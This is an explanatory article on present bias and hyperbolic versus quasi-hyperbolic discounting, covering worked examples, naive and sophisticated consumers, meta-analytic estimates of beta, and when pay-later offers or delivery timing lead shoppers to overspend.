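# Present bias, hyperbolic discounting and consumers' vulnerability to algorithmic nudges and manipulative selling

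## What hyperbolic discounting is and why it makes people reverse their plans

Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in which the value people put on something drops steeply over the first days or weeks of delay, and then more and more slowly. People who discount this way make plans and then abandon them when the moment comes. For example, a shopper looks at her bank balance and decides to cook the following Friday instead of paying $40 for a delivered dinner. When Friday comes, she orders the dinner anyway, even though the menu, the price, her income and her opinion of the food have not changed.

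Economists use the term present bias for the tendency behind this, which is to give extra weight to whatever happens now, beyond the steady discount people ordinarily apply to later things. It is often used to explain low savings, abandoned diets and a good deal of shopping. A shopper can make her plans whenever she likes, but the seller mostly decides when an offer appears, how long it lasts and when payment is due. A theory of how preferences change between planning and buying is therefore useful to sellers and to anyone who wants to protect buyers. The theory is easy to overapply, because many regretted purchases have nothing to do with present bias, and working out which ones do takes a little algebra.

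### A constant rate never changes anyone's mind

Discounting means giving a future benefit or cost less weight than the same benefit or cost today. People do this for many reasons, such as the chance that a shop may go bust or that their tastes may change. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) distinguish such reasons from the narrower preference for satisfaction sooner, which the formulas below describe.

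The standard economic model is exponential discounting:

V = A × δ^D

A is the size of the benefit, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed benefit is worth to the person today. The discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that she applies once for each day of waiting. With δ = 0.98, each day of delay reduces the benefit's value to her by 2 percent. Strictly, A is an amount of utility, the economists' word for satisfaction, but dollars can stand in for it for now.

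If this person can have $50 now or $65 in 14 days, she takes the $50, because the $65 is worth 65 × 0.98^14, or about $49.0, to her today. If both payments are delayed by 60 days, she chooses between $50 in 60 days and $65 in 74 days. These are worth $14.9 and $14.6 to her today, so she still prefers the $50. Someone more patient, with δ = 0.99, prefers the $65 in both cases ($56.5 against $50 without the delay, and $30.9 against $27.4 with it).

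The far choice compares 50 × δ^60 with 65 × δ^74. Dividing both sides by δ^60 leaves 50 against 65 × δ^14, which is the near choice. Any common delay cancels in the same way, because a constant rate shrinks both options by the same proportion. Someone who discounts at a constant rate, however impatient, will therefore never decide against a dinner one week and order it the next unless she has learned something in between.

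A constant rate also fails to describe people who are even mildly impatient over a few days. In *Present Bias*, a short review of two decades of research, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider somebody who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. At a constant rate the 1 percent compounds, and a day one year off gets a weight of 0.026, so today matters about 40 times as much. They take it as obvious that nobody feels this way. The person who prefers $50 now to $65 in a fortnight is a more extreme case. A constant rate can explain her choice only if her δ is about 0.981 or lower, which gives a day one year off a weight of roughly one thousandth or less. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that any noticeable discounting over short delays is evidence of present bias. That inference holds for pleasures and pains but is shakier for cash, since she may simply doubt that the $65 will ever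 arrive.

### The hyperbola

Psychologists prefer a different curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A, D and V have the same meanings as before. The new symbol, k, sets how steeply value falls with delay, and a larger k means a less patient person. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, an encyclopedia entry on how researchers measure discounting, credits this version to the psychologist James Mazur, who published it in 1987.

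If k = 0.05 a day in the same offer, the immediate $50 is worth its full $50, while the $65 is worth 65 / (1 + 0.05 × 14) = 65 / 1.7 = $38.24. She readily takes the $50. Adding 60 days to both dates leaves the amounts and the 14-day gap unchanged, but the $50 is now worth 50 / 4 = $12.50 and the $65 is worth 65 / 4.7 = $13.83, so she prefers the $65.

Her preference reverses because adding 14 days raises the denominator by a larger percentage when the earlier payment is close. If that payment is available today, the extra 14 days raise the denominator from 1 to 1.7, an increase of 70 percent. If it is 60 days away, they raise it from 4 to 4.7, an increase of 17.5 percent. She therefore asks for $85 to wait two weeks from today, but less than $59 to wait the same two weeks starting 60 days from now. She plans to wait for the larger sum while the earlier payment is more than about 27 days away,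 and to take the smaller sum once it is closer.

### Beta and delta

Economists mostly use a simpler device. They keep the constant rate and add a single penalty for everything that is not now:

V = A when D = 0, and V = β × δ^D × A when D is 1 or more

Here δ is the steady discount factor from before, and β (beta) is a weight between 0 and 1 applied once to everything in the future. A β of 1 means no present bias, and the formula becomes the exponential one. Collins's textbook chapter *Present bias* gives an example with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, where a benefit one period away has a weight of 0.675 and a benefit two periods away has a weight of 0.61. The first period of delay reduces the weight by almost a third, and each later period reduces it by a tenth of what remains.

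For the choice between $50 and $65, set β = 0.75 and δ = 1, so that all the discounting comes from β. When the $50 is available immediately, she compares it with 0.75 × $65 = $48.75 and takes the $50. When both payments are 60 days further away, β applies to both, so she compares $37.50 with $48.75 and prefers to wait. The hyperbolic function produced the same reversal.

| | $50 now | $65 in 14 days | $50 in 60 days | $65 in 74 days |
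|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, δ = 0.98 | **50** | 49.0 | **14.9** | 14.6 |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.05 | **50** | 38.2 | 12.5 | **13.8** |
| β = 0.75, δ = 1 | **50** | 48.75 | 37.5 | **48.75** |

(Bold marks the option she picks from each pair.)

Anyone with a β above about 0.77 would have waited in both cases, so the reversal depends on the size of β, and estimates of β vary widely.

The two curves differ on when she changes her mind. On the hyperbola, she switched to the smaller reward almost four weeks before it was available. With beta and delta, as Cheung stresses, she switches only when the smaller reward is available immediately, and one day earlier she still fully intends to wait. A seller can therefore tempt a buyer with something that arrives next week if the hyperbola is right, but if beta and delta are right, the offer has to bring some pleasure now. Its success then depends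 on how long "now" lasts, which Ericson and Laibson (2018) list as an open question in *Intertemporal Choice*, a long survey of the field.

So far dollars have stood in for satisfaction, but that doesn't work for purchases. Present bias applies to when people enjoy or suffer things. O'Donoghue and Rabin complain in their review that newcomers apply it instead to when money changes hands. When a shopper buys something, she feels the loss of whatever she must go without to pay for it, and that loss usually comes later, whichever day her card is charged.

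In the dinner example, the meal might give her $32 worth of enjoyment tonight, while its $40 price means giving up $40 worth of other things in the coming weeks. Her β is 0.75 and her δ is 1. Tonight the enjoyment counts in full and the price counts at three quarters, so she weighs 32 against 30 and orders. Last week both were in the future and counted at three quarters, so she weighed 24 against 30 and decided to cook. For any purchase of this kind, present bias changes her decision only when the item is worth between β times the price and the full price to her, which here is between $30 and $40. If the dinner were worth $45 to her, she would have planned to order it, and if it were worth $25, she would skip it even tonight.

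### Time inconsistency

What happened to the shopper is an example of time inconsistency, which means ranking the same two options differently as the moment of choice comes nearer, with no new information. Someone who orders because her oven broke on Thursday has learned something new, so her change of mind is consistent.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz imagined a person who chooses the best spending plan for the years ahead and is free to reconsider it at every later date. Strotz concluded that the person will generally not stick to the plan, even if everything turns out exactly as expected. The plan that was best in January is no longer best in March, because the person now weighs future spending by how far it is from March rather than from January.

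Strotz gives the example of a man looking forward to champagne on the 26th of September. He may value it because that date is his birthday, or he may give it more weight simply because it is getting close. The birthday reason is as good in May as in August, so it never upsets a plan, but closeness changes every day and can upset one. Strotz proved that if people discount by closeness, only a constant discount rate keeps every plan intact. Ericson and Laibson add that a constant rate is not the only way to be consistent. A person whose weights for particular calendar dates never change will also keep her plans, however odd those weights are.

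### Who sees it coming

The formulas leave out whether a consumer knows about her own present bias, which matters a great deal when she buys. A naive consumer does not foresee it, so she has a β of 0.75 tonight but believes it will be 1 from tomorrow. A sophisticated consumer knows it will still be 0.75 next Friday. Partly naive consumers know they have a present bias but underestimate it.

The standard analysis is O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), which studies a person who must do something exactly once and can decide each week only whether to do it now. In one example, she has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays and cannot afford a ticket without it. The films get better every week, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1.

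Without present bias, the coupon holder would wait for the film worth 13. A naive holder with present bias plans to do the same. On the first Saturday she compares 3 now with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits. On the second she waits again, because 5 is still less than 6.5. On the third, 8 is more than 6.5, so she uses the coupon a week before the film she had planned to see.

The sophisticated holder does worse. She knows that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second Saturday she would compare the film worth 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and give in then too. She correctly foresees this as well, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 with half of 5, which is 2.5, sees no point in holding out, and goes to the worst film of the four.

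A partially naive holder may or may not behave like a fully naive one. Suppose her real β is 0.5 but she believes it will be 0.7 from next week on. She then predicts that on the third Saturday she will weigh 8 against 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 and wait, so she behaves exactly like the fully naive holder. If she believes it will be 0.6, she compares 8 with 7.8, predicts that she will not wait, and goes to the first film. Her behaviour changes at a belief of about 0.62. People with similar beliefs about their own weakness can therefore behave quite differently, which makes it hard to infer anyone's self-knowledge from a single purchase.

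When the unpleasant part comes first, the sophisticated person does better than the naive one. In the companion example, a person has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. Someone with no present bias writes it on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3. The naive person tells herself each week that she will do it next week, and ends up missing the film worth 13. The sophisticated person puts it off once, then writes it on the second Saturday because she foresees that she would otherwise delay again. O'Donoghue and Rabin show more generally that when the unpleasant part is immediate, even a slight present bias can seriously harm naive people but not sophisticated ones, and that the reverse is true when the reward is immediate. Buying a treat resembles the coupon example. Cancelling a subscription resembles the report, because it is a small nuisance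 now for a benefit later, so self-knowledge helps people more with cancelling a subscription than with resisting a treat.

Whether people foresee their own present bias also determines whether they want to restrict their future choices. The sophisticated coupon holder would swap her coupon for one valid only on the last Saturday, because she values that one at 6.5 and her current one at 3. The naive holder sees no point in the swap, since she is sure she will wait until the last Saturday anyway. If the shopper deciding about dinner is sophisticated, then last week she would have paid up to $8 out of her future spending to make tonight's order impossible, because the order costs her $8 on balance. If she is naive, she would have paid nothing, because she had already decided to cook and was sure she would. The shoppers who most need such a restriction may therefore be the least interested in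 one.

Whether people bind themselves does not reliably show whether they are sophisticated or naive. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less often than his theory suggested because the future is uncertain, and it can be worth giving something up to keep one's options open. A perfectly sophisticated shopper might keep the delivery app in case she comes home ill. Behaviour that resembles self-binding may also have another explanation. O'Donoghue and Rabin's review describes people who keep buying snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper. They may know that they would empty a large packet in an evening, or they may naively believe, each time, that this will be the last packet they want.

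The strength of a person's bias is not a reliable guide to whether they will abandon a plan, either. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017), a computer science paper on designing incentives for present-biased people, describes two naive runners with two weeks to train for a race. Each week they choose an easy workout (an effort of 1) or a hard one (3 in the first week, 9 in the second). The race itself takes an effort of 13 after two easy weeks, 1 after two hard weeks, and 16 after a mixture. Suppose β, the weight a runner gives to future effort and rewards, is 0.49 for Alice and 0.51 for Bob. To Alice, the easy programme looks like an effort of 1 + 0.49 × 14 = 7.86 and the hard one 7.90, so she picks the easy one and stays with it. To Bob, they look like 8.14 and 8.10, so he starts on the hard one. In the second week, the hard workout looks like 9.51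 to him and switching looks like 9.16, so he switches. He has now done more work than Alice and faces a harder race. With a prize worth 27 at the finish, Alice runs and Bob gives up, although he is less biased.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect, probably rightly, that most people are a mixture of naive and sophisticated. People pay for clinics and savings clubs that limit their choices, which a fully naive person would not do. But they also repeatedly say they will start a diet tomorrow, which suggests some naivety.

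### What present bias is not

Several other things make people buy what they later regret or spend earlier than seems wise, and observers can find them hard to tell apart.

Plain impatience is a low δ. A shopper who is merely impatient planned last week to order the dinner, orders it, and does not feel that anything went wrong. Researchers often measure impatience and then use it to explain lapses of self-control, but Cheung points out that differences in steady patience predict who is more short-sighted in general and do not predict who gives in to temptation.

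Impulsiveness is broader than present bias. In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin note that people also give too much weight to things that are physically close or that catch the eye. A chocolate bar at the checkout is immediately available, close and conspicuous, so we can't tell from a sale which of these led the shopper to buy it.

Projection bias is the mistake of assuming that today's mood or appetite will last. Someone who shops hungry and fills the trolley with food for the whole week mispredicts what she will want on Thursday. She is not grabbing an immediate pleasure, since most of the food is for later. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who wrote a 2003 paper on projection bias with George Loewenstein, warn in their review that economists are prone to blame present bias for this sort of behaviour.

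In the temptation model of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, an option can hurt a person even if she never takes it. Ericson and Laibson give the example of someone who always exercises instead of napping but would still prefer a day when napping was not possible, because resisting the nap is tiring. Her preferences never change, so she is not time-inconsistent. A present-biased shopper pays to remove the delivery app only if doing so will change what she eats, whereas a tempted one may pay even if she would have cooked anyway.

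Uncertainty about the future can produce the same curve. If a later reward may never come, and a person is unsure how big that risk is, each day that passes without a mishap suggests that the risk was small. Ericson and Laibson point out that she will look like a hyperbolic discounter, because her discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens, but she has no self-control problem and no reason to restrict her own choices. They prefer the term "present-focused" for all models in which people choose less patiently for today than for later, because calling this a bias presupposes a mistake.

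### Where the idea came from

Complaints about impatience are ancient, and economists discussed it in psychological terms long before they had formulas. Frederick and colleagues begin their history in 1834 with the Scottish economist John Rae, who thought that the actual presence of a desired object excited people and made them vividly imagine the pleasure it would bring. In 1937, Paul Samuelson combined all such motives into a single number, the constant discount rate, though he wrote that it was "completely arbitrary to assume" that people behave this way. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest.

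Strotz returned to the question in the 1950s. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing whatever is near and that parents and social pressure train them out of it, with varying success. He applied this to selling, and took instalment plans for used cars with "no down payment and nothing due for two months" as evidence that such enticements work. He also blamed spending sprees among poorer Americans on a failure to cope with the conflict between present and future selves, but this claim had weaker support. The researchers whose observations he used had attributed the same behaviour to insecure and irregular incomes, and Strotz had no data that could decide between the two explanations.

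In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists including Richard Herrnstein and George Ainslie found in laboratory studies that a hyperbola was a good description of how animals respond to delayed rewards. Ainslie and others then applied the idea to people.

In a 1981 survey, Richard Thaler asked people how large a prize would have to be for them to wait for it instead of taking a smaller one today. *Exponential discounting anomalies*, by Collins, reports that when the smaller prize was $15, the median answers were $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for one year and $100 for three years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 percent. For delays of one month, according to Ericson and Laibson, Thaler's median rates ranged from 40 to 345 percent depending on the size of the prize.

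Thaler's figures fit the beta-delta formula less well than its popularity would suggest. The formula treats only the present as special, so it predicts a steady rate after the first drop. But the replies imply a yearly rate of about 92 percent between the third month and the end of the first year, and about 26 percent over the next two years. The rate keeps falling, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. This is limited evidence, because the prizes were imaginary sums of cash and people tend to ask for a smaller percentage when the amounts are larger.

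David Laibson brought the idea into mainstream economics in the 1990s. His *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) took the beta-delta formula from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had used it to model how much one generation cares about the next, and applied it to one person's present and future selves. He called the formula "quasi-hyperbolic" because it copied the main feature of the hyperbola and was much easier to work with. Laibson used it to study saving. A house or a pension, like the goose that laid the golden eggs, protects its owner from overspending because she cannot spend it immediately. He argued that financial innovation may leave people worse off by making their wealth too easy to spend. O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the phrase "present-biased preferences" to name the human tendency rather than the shape of a curve.

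Researchers have not settled whether the hyperbola or the beta-delta curve is right. O'Donoghue and Rabin believe that the great bulk of the effect comes from extra weight on the present, and they cite experiments that find steady discounting between two future dates. They also admit that there is little direct evidence comparing the two forms. Psychologists usually test the hyperbola against a constant rate, while economists stay within beta and delta, and Cheung finds it surprising that so few studies could compare the two. *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, an article that defends Ainslie's original hyperbola, argues that beta and delta have trouble explaining how people resist a temptation while looking straight at it, as some shoppers do every day. According to the article, the pure hyperbola can explain this, but knowing a person's past incentives would then no longer be enough to predict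 what she will choose.

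## How strong present bias is and how researchers measure it

With a β of 0.75, the shopper in the dinner example gives in to any $40 dinner that is worth between $30 and $40 to her. With a β of 0.95, she gives in only when the dinner is worth between $38 and $40, so present bias would explain very few purchases. Researchers have published estimates at both levels, and much of their disagreement comes from what they offered people and how they asked.

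### Estimating β from choices

To estimate β, a researcher needs the same person to choose at least twice, once with an immediate reward and once with both rewards in the future. Economists usually do this with a choice list. In every row, the participant chooses between $50 in one month and a sum today that shrinks from row to row. Suppose the row where she switches shows that she values $40 today as much as $50 in a month. The researcher then delays both payments by a month, and this time she switches at $45. Neither payment in the second list is immediate, so her answer depends only on δ, which is 45/50 = 0.9 a month. In the first list, β × δ = 40/50 = 0.8, so β is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

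This arithmetic assumes that $50 is exactly 25 percent more satisfying than $40. Cheung gives the example of someone who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow. She may be impatient, or she may not get much out of a second apple. In 2012 the economists James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the convex time budget to separate these explanations. The participant divides a sum between two dates, and whatever she leaves for the later date earns interest. She should put the whole sum on whichever date suits her better if every extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, but she will tend to split it if extra dollars matter less and less. By varying the dates and the interest rate over about 20 questions, the researcher can estimate β, δ and the value of extra dollars from the same answers.

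With either method, participants usually answer everything on one day, so the researcher never sees them change their minds. They say what they would choose for a date two months away, and the researcher assumes that when the date comes they will choose as they now do for today. A stricter design asks them in advance and again on the day, but it costs more and loses the participants who don't come back. Cheung, Tymula and Wang followed Chinese students in this way for *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (2022), and they argue that only this design tests for inconsistent planning.

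Some researchers replace money with things that people consume or endure on the spot. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which thirsty people chose between an earlier squirt of juice and one that came five minutes later. About 40 percent took the earlier squirt when it came immediately, 30 percent when it was 10 minutes away and 20 percent when it was 20 minutes away. The beta-delta model predicts the first drop, but it predicts the second only if the extra weight on "now" fades gradually over several minutes.

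In another experiment that Cohen and colleagues review, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had people plan work for future weeks and then let some of them revise the plan when the time came. People tended to postpone the work. The researchers found much less inconsistency in choices about money.

### Why money is a poor test

The date on which people receive money is a poor guide to when they enjoy what it buys. According to Cohen and colleagues, a 20-year-old who plans her spending sensibly should respond to a $100 windfall by spending about $5 more a year, or roughly a penny a day. Receiving the $100 today rather than next month would hardly change what she consumes. If she can save and borrow at 10 percent, she should choose the later payment whenever waiting earns her more than 10 percent, even if she badly wants a treat tonight, because she can borrow to buy it. Researchers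 can then infer the interest rate she faces from her answers, but almost nothing about her β. Yet nearly 90 percent of the 222 papers that Cohen and colleagues examined assumed that people consume money on the day they receive it.

The evidence is mostly against that assumption. In one study, more than half of the people who took a cheque immediately instead of a larger one two weeks later left it uncashed for over two weeks. In another, which followed 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974, the return people demanded for waiting rose by 35 percentage points, but it fell for households whose finances improved. In a third, low-income Americans' present bias over money differed before and after payday, while their present bias over work did not.

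Saving and borrowing can hide present bias, but doubts about payment can make people appear present-biased when they aren't. A participant may choose cash today over a payment next month because she doubts the later payment will arrive. When both payments are in the future, the doubt applies to both, so she is willing to wait. Together, these choices look like those of someone with a β below 1. The trouble of collecting a later payment has the same effect. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore gave participants a business card to use if a payment failed to arrive, and split the participation fee between the two dates so that everyone had to collect something on both.

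Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, regard both problems as minor in well-run experiments. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, pools 1,050 estimates. It finds that studies that equalised the effort of collecting payments reported systematically higher values of β, so the precaution seems to make some difference.

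### What the averages are

The best current figures come from *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which pools the results of 86 studies. It estimates β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), after correcting for selective reporting. For non-monetary rewards, it estimates β at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and finds no sign of selective reporting. Present bias is stronger for real effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards such as real consumption. The non-monetary estimate includes effort, so β for consumption alone is probably a little below 0.750.

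At a β of 0.938, the person choosing between $50 now and $65 in two weeks would value the $65 at about $61 and wait. For the dinner, which she eats tonight, the average β is about 0.75, as in the example. The interval around that average implies that present bias leads her to buy a $40 dinner once its value to her reaches a threshold somewhere between $26 and $34.

The same team's earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), reported noticeably lower values. Imai and colleagues, who used only convex time budgets, had found values close to 1 for money.

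| | Data | β for money | β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, 2019 | 220 estimates, 28 articles | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.91 (effort only) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | 81 estimates, 62 papers | 0.82 (0.87 corrected) | 0.66 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 86 studies | 0.938 (corrected) | 0.750 |

The figure for money moved towards 1 partly because of a correction for selective reporting. Small, noisy studies should overestimate and underestimate the true value about equally often. In the 2021 data, noisy studies with a high β were much scarcer than those with a low β, which suggests that researchers had left some of the high results unpublished. Filling in the missing studies statistically raised the average from 0.82 to 0.87.

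Study methods were also changing. Cheung and colleagues found in 2021 that estimates for money had risen towards 1 over the years. Convex time budgets had become more popular, and studies using them averaged 0.98. Newer experiments also tended to take more care over trust and the effort of collecting payments. Any later collection of studies would include more of this newer work.

The estimate of 0.750 for other rewards is uncertain. The 2021 version had only 13 estimates for anything other than money, and just two of them concerned food. The claim that these results were not selectively reported is also disputable. Imai and colleagues found signs of selective reporting that were stronger for effort than for money. Two of their corrections left β for effort at 0.90 and 0.93, but a third raised it to 0.99. In the 2026 thesis, selective reporting also appears mainly in field and real-effort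 studies, and the corrected average over all rewards is between 0.95 and 0.99. Present bias over immediate pleasures is probably real and clearly stronger than over money, but 0.75 may exaggerate it.

### Other reasons why discount rates fall

Researchers often estimate β from a discount curve. They ask people about delays of a week, a month and several years, find that the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows, and fit the beta-delta formula. But several things besides present bias can make the rate fall.

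Uncertainty about whether a later reward will arrive is one possible explanation, but not a complete one. The juice drinkers received everything within an hour, and discount rates also fall in experiments where participants are told to treat every payment as certain. Impatience may also vary from day to day. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows with a model that random variation in discounting can produce the same reversals as a β below 1.

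People are also insensitive to the length of an interval. Someone might ask for 10 percent extra to wait from now until June and another 10 percent to wait from June until December, which compounds to 21 percent, but ask for only 15 percent to wait from now until December. Her monthly rate is lower over the longer delay, although she gives no special weight to today. This pattern can be mistaken for present bias. In *Quasi-exponential discounting*, Cheung, MacGibbon and colleagues (2024) used the formula to estimate a highly significant β of 0.833, yet their participants' choices did not depend on whether the earlier payment was immediate. A fixed penalty for any delay, whenever it begins, fitted the choices well.

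People who choose between sums of money may not be discounting. In *Money Earlier or Later?*, Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) found that simple rules of thumb predict these choices better than discounting models do. The best rules combine the absolute and percentage differences between the options. A wait of 14 days is long compared with no wait, but 74 days is only 23 percent longer than 60. A shopper who prefers a smaller sum today to a larger one in 14 days, but treats 60 and 74 days as roughly the same, will take the larger sum when choosing between those later dates and will appear to have reversed her preference.

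*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) reports an experiment in which people valued immediate payments, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent each time. The right answer in that example is $30.64, and β should be 1 because there is no waiting. People undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. Fitting the usual formula to their answers gave a β of 0.85, about as low as the 2021 averages for money. The implied yearly discount rate fell 86 percent as steeply as it did in the same questions with real delays.

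Enke and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of their answers and repeated some questions. When people were certain and consistent, the decline in the discount rate was only a tenth as strong as in other cases. The researchers conclude that mistakes in valuation cause at least 90 percent of the decline. The decline became steeper when they wrote the dates or amounts as arithmetic problems, such as "(6*2/3-3) years", and gave participants 25 seconds to answer.

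One test avoids this problem by keeping the interval the same and moving both payments into the future, so that errors about the length of a delay should affect both choices alike. Enke and colleagues did this with real delays and found that people became less impatient by 3 to 4 percentage points a year, including when the reward was a food delivery voucher valid for only a week. People who were unsure of their answers showed the effect no more strongly than others. In the shrinking task, the same change made people look more impatient. That also counts against the rule of thumb as the cause, because 4 and 8 shrinkings should look as similar as 4 and 8 months. Present bias over money is therefore real but small, much smaller than the curves suggest.

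People's willingness to restrict their own choices is further evidence of present bias, since none of these rival explanations gives them an obvious reason to do so. Cohen and colleagues describe a Philippine study in which about a quarter of people accepted a savings account that locked up their money and paid no extra interest. This evidence is weaker than it once seemed, because people may also choose such accounts out of confusion.

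### How much people differ

Estimates of β vary a great deal between studies, and chance accounted for almost none of that variation in the 2021 meta-analysis. Of its estimates for money, 57 percent showed present bias, 36 percent showed none and 7 percent showed the opposite, extra weight on the future. Adults in general were more biased than university students, who make up a large part of the samples. Cheung and colleagues point out that students who sign up for an experiment and arrive on time may not have much of a self-control problem.

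Estimates of β from everyday behaviour also vary with income. One analysis of how unemployed people look for work gave a β of about 0.5 for low-wage workers and 0.9 for high-wage ones. Among American pensioners, only those short of cash ate as though their β was well below 1. They may be more biased, or they may lack the savings to make up for a lapse. Such estimates are also less exact than they appear. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that such data usually determine β in principle but give imprecise estimates of it, because the variation economists use captures preference reversals poorly.

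It is unclear whether a person has one β for everything. Cheung, Tymula and Wang followed 697 low-income Chinese students, who were present-biased over both food and money. When the students decided on the day, they took 4.2 percent more food and 7 percent more money on the sooner date than they had chosen in advance. Students who were more biased about food tended to be more biased about money (a correlation of about 0.6). But Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found practically no correlation between present bias over money and present bias over work.

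Individual measurements are also unstable. When Enke and colleagues repeated a question within one session, people gave a different answer 60 percent of the time. When other researchers repeated their questions months later, the correlation between people's first and second sets of answers was roughly a third, so one set predicts only about a tenth of the variation in the other. An individual's β combines several such answers and is presumably even less stable.

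Measured patience is also a weak predictor of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues report that in almost all studies it explains less than 5 percent of the differences in behaviour such as saving or exercise. The Chinese students' answers did predict their drinking and school results, but such measurements are still a poor basis for labelling a particular shopper as present-biased.

Researchers also can't treat the average β as a typical consumer's. A mean of 0.75 could come from a population where everyone has a β of 0.75, or from one where half have a β of 0.5 and half have no present bias. If the $40 dinner is worth $32 to everyone, the whole first population orders it, but only half of the second does. If it is worth $22, nobody in the first population orders it, but half of the second still does.

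## When present bias leads to overspending

Whether a low β makes people overspend depends on when they enjoy a purchase and when they give something up for it. The shopper overspent on dinner because she enjoyed the meal that night and went without other things over the following weeks. With the same β, she would buy too little of anything she pays for now and enjoys later.

### Four combinations of pleasure and cost

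Suppose an item costs $100, and the shopper's β is still 0.75 and her δ still 1. The price again represents whatever she must give up to buy it. She buys the item if she values it more than what she gives up, after discounting everything in the future by a quarter.

| She enjoys it | She bears the cost | Value to her | What she compares | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Later | $90 | 90 against 75 | Buys, and loses $10 |
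| Now | Now | $90 | 90 against 100 | Does not buy |
| Later | Now | $120 | 90 against 100 | Does not buy, and misses a gain of $20 |
| Later | Later | $90 | 67.5 against 75 | Does not buy, as planned |
| Later | Later | $120 | 90 against 75 | Buys, as planned |

Present bias makes her overspend only when the pleasure comes now and the cost comes later, because she then buys anything worth more than $75 to her. When the cost comes first, she buys nothing worth less than about $133, so she may skip a course that starts next month even though it is well worth the fee. When both come now or both come later, her cutoff is $100, the same as in her plans.

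Most online orders arrive days later, which under the beta-delta model should protect shoppers from overspending. A shopper will order less than she planned if she feels the cost today, and exactly what she planned if she feels it later. Takeaways and film rentals are exceptions because they arrive almost at once. Ordering may also be fun in itself, which would make some of the pleasure immediate even if the parcel comes later.

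Hyperbolic discounting leaves more room for overspending on delivered goods. Suppose a shopper's discount rate k is 0.01 a day, the item is worth $90 to her and arrives in 5 days, and she pays $100 in 30 days. She values the item at 90 / 1.05 = $85.70 and the payment at 100 / 1.3 = $76.90, so she orders. She would have refused only if asked more than 120 days before ordering.

### When the cost really comes

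A shopper with savings or room on her credit card can put off cutting back until next month, whichever day she pays for the dinner. Someone with an empty account and a full card has to go without something this week. Her lack of money restrains her spending, much as Laibson thought that wealth tied up in a house protects its owner from overspending.

An offer to pay later should therefore make a large difference only to present-biased shoppers without savings. It lowers the minimum value at which they will buy a $100 treat from $100 to $75, while for those with savings the minimum is $75 whether they pay now or later.

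Letting shoppers pay later can also raise sales when they are short of cash but have no present bias. Suppose a shopper's β is 1, but money is so tight that going without $100 this week would hurt as much as going without $130 next month. If she has to pay today, she buys a $100 item only if it is worth more than $130 to her. If she can pay next month, she buys it if it is worth more than $100, and every extra purchase makes her better off. Because sales rise in both cases, a shop can't tell cash shortage from present bias without knowing what the extra items were worth to buyers.

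Paying is also unpleasant in itself, and people feel this when they pay. *Discussion of "Buy Now, Pay Later and Impulse Shopping"* (Guttman-Kenney, 2024) lists the separation of this "pain of payment" from the pleasure of buying as one of the attractions of paying later. Suppose paying is as unpleasant as losing $10. For a shopper with savings and a β of 0.75, the cutoff is then $85 if she pays now and $82.50 if she pays later, so present bias alone gives her little reason to care about the delay. Paying later would affect her more if it hurt less in total, for example because she barely notices three small automatic instalments, but that effect would not come from present bias.

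### Groceries ordered in advance

If people give in to temptation more as delivery gets closer, the same customer should buy differently for tomorrow than for the end of the week. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, tested this with more than a million orders that an online grocer in North America delivered in 2005. Customers completed their orders one to five days before delivery. The researchers compared orders from the same customer, so lasting differences between careful and careless shoppers could not explain the result.

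Customers spent about 2 percent less, or $2.70, for each extra day between order and delivery. To compare what they bought, the researchers had 154 people rate grocery categories by how indulgent and how virtuous it would be to choose them. Between two and five days ahead, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points and lowered the share on treats by 0.04 points. The shift is tiny. An order placed five days ahead contained about 20 cents less in treats than one placed two days ahead.

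The pattern fits neither formula well. Under the beta-delta formula, the delay should not matter, because all these deliveries lie in the future. Under hyperbolic discounting, it should matter most at the shortest delays, but orders for the next day contained about the same mix as orders for two days ahead. Milkman and colleagues then surveyed 230 people and found that those who imagined ordering for tomorrow were more likely to have particular meals in mind, and that people tend to choose healthier food for planned meals. This explanation may well be right, but they looked for it after seeing the anomaly.

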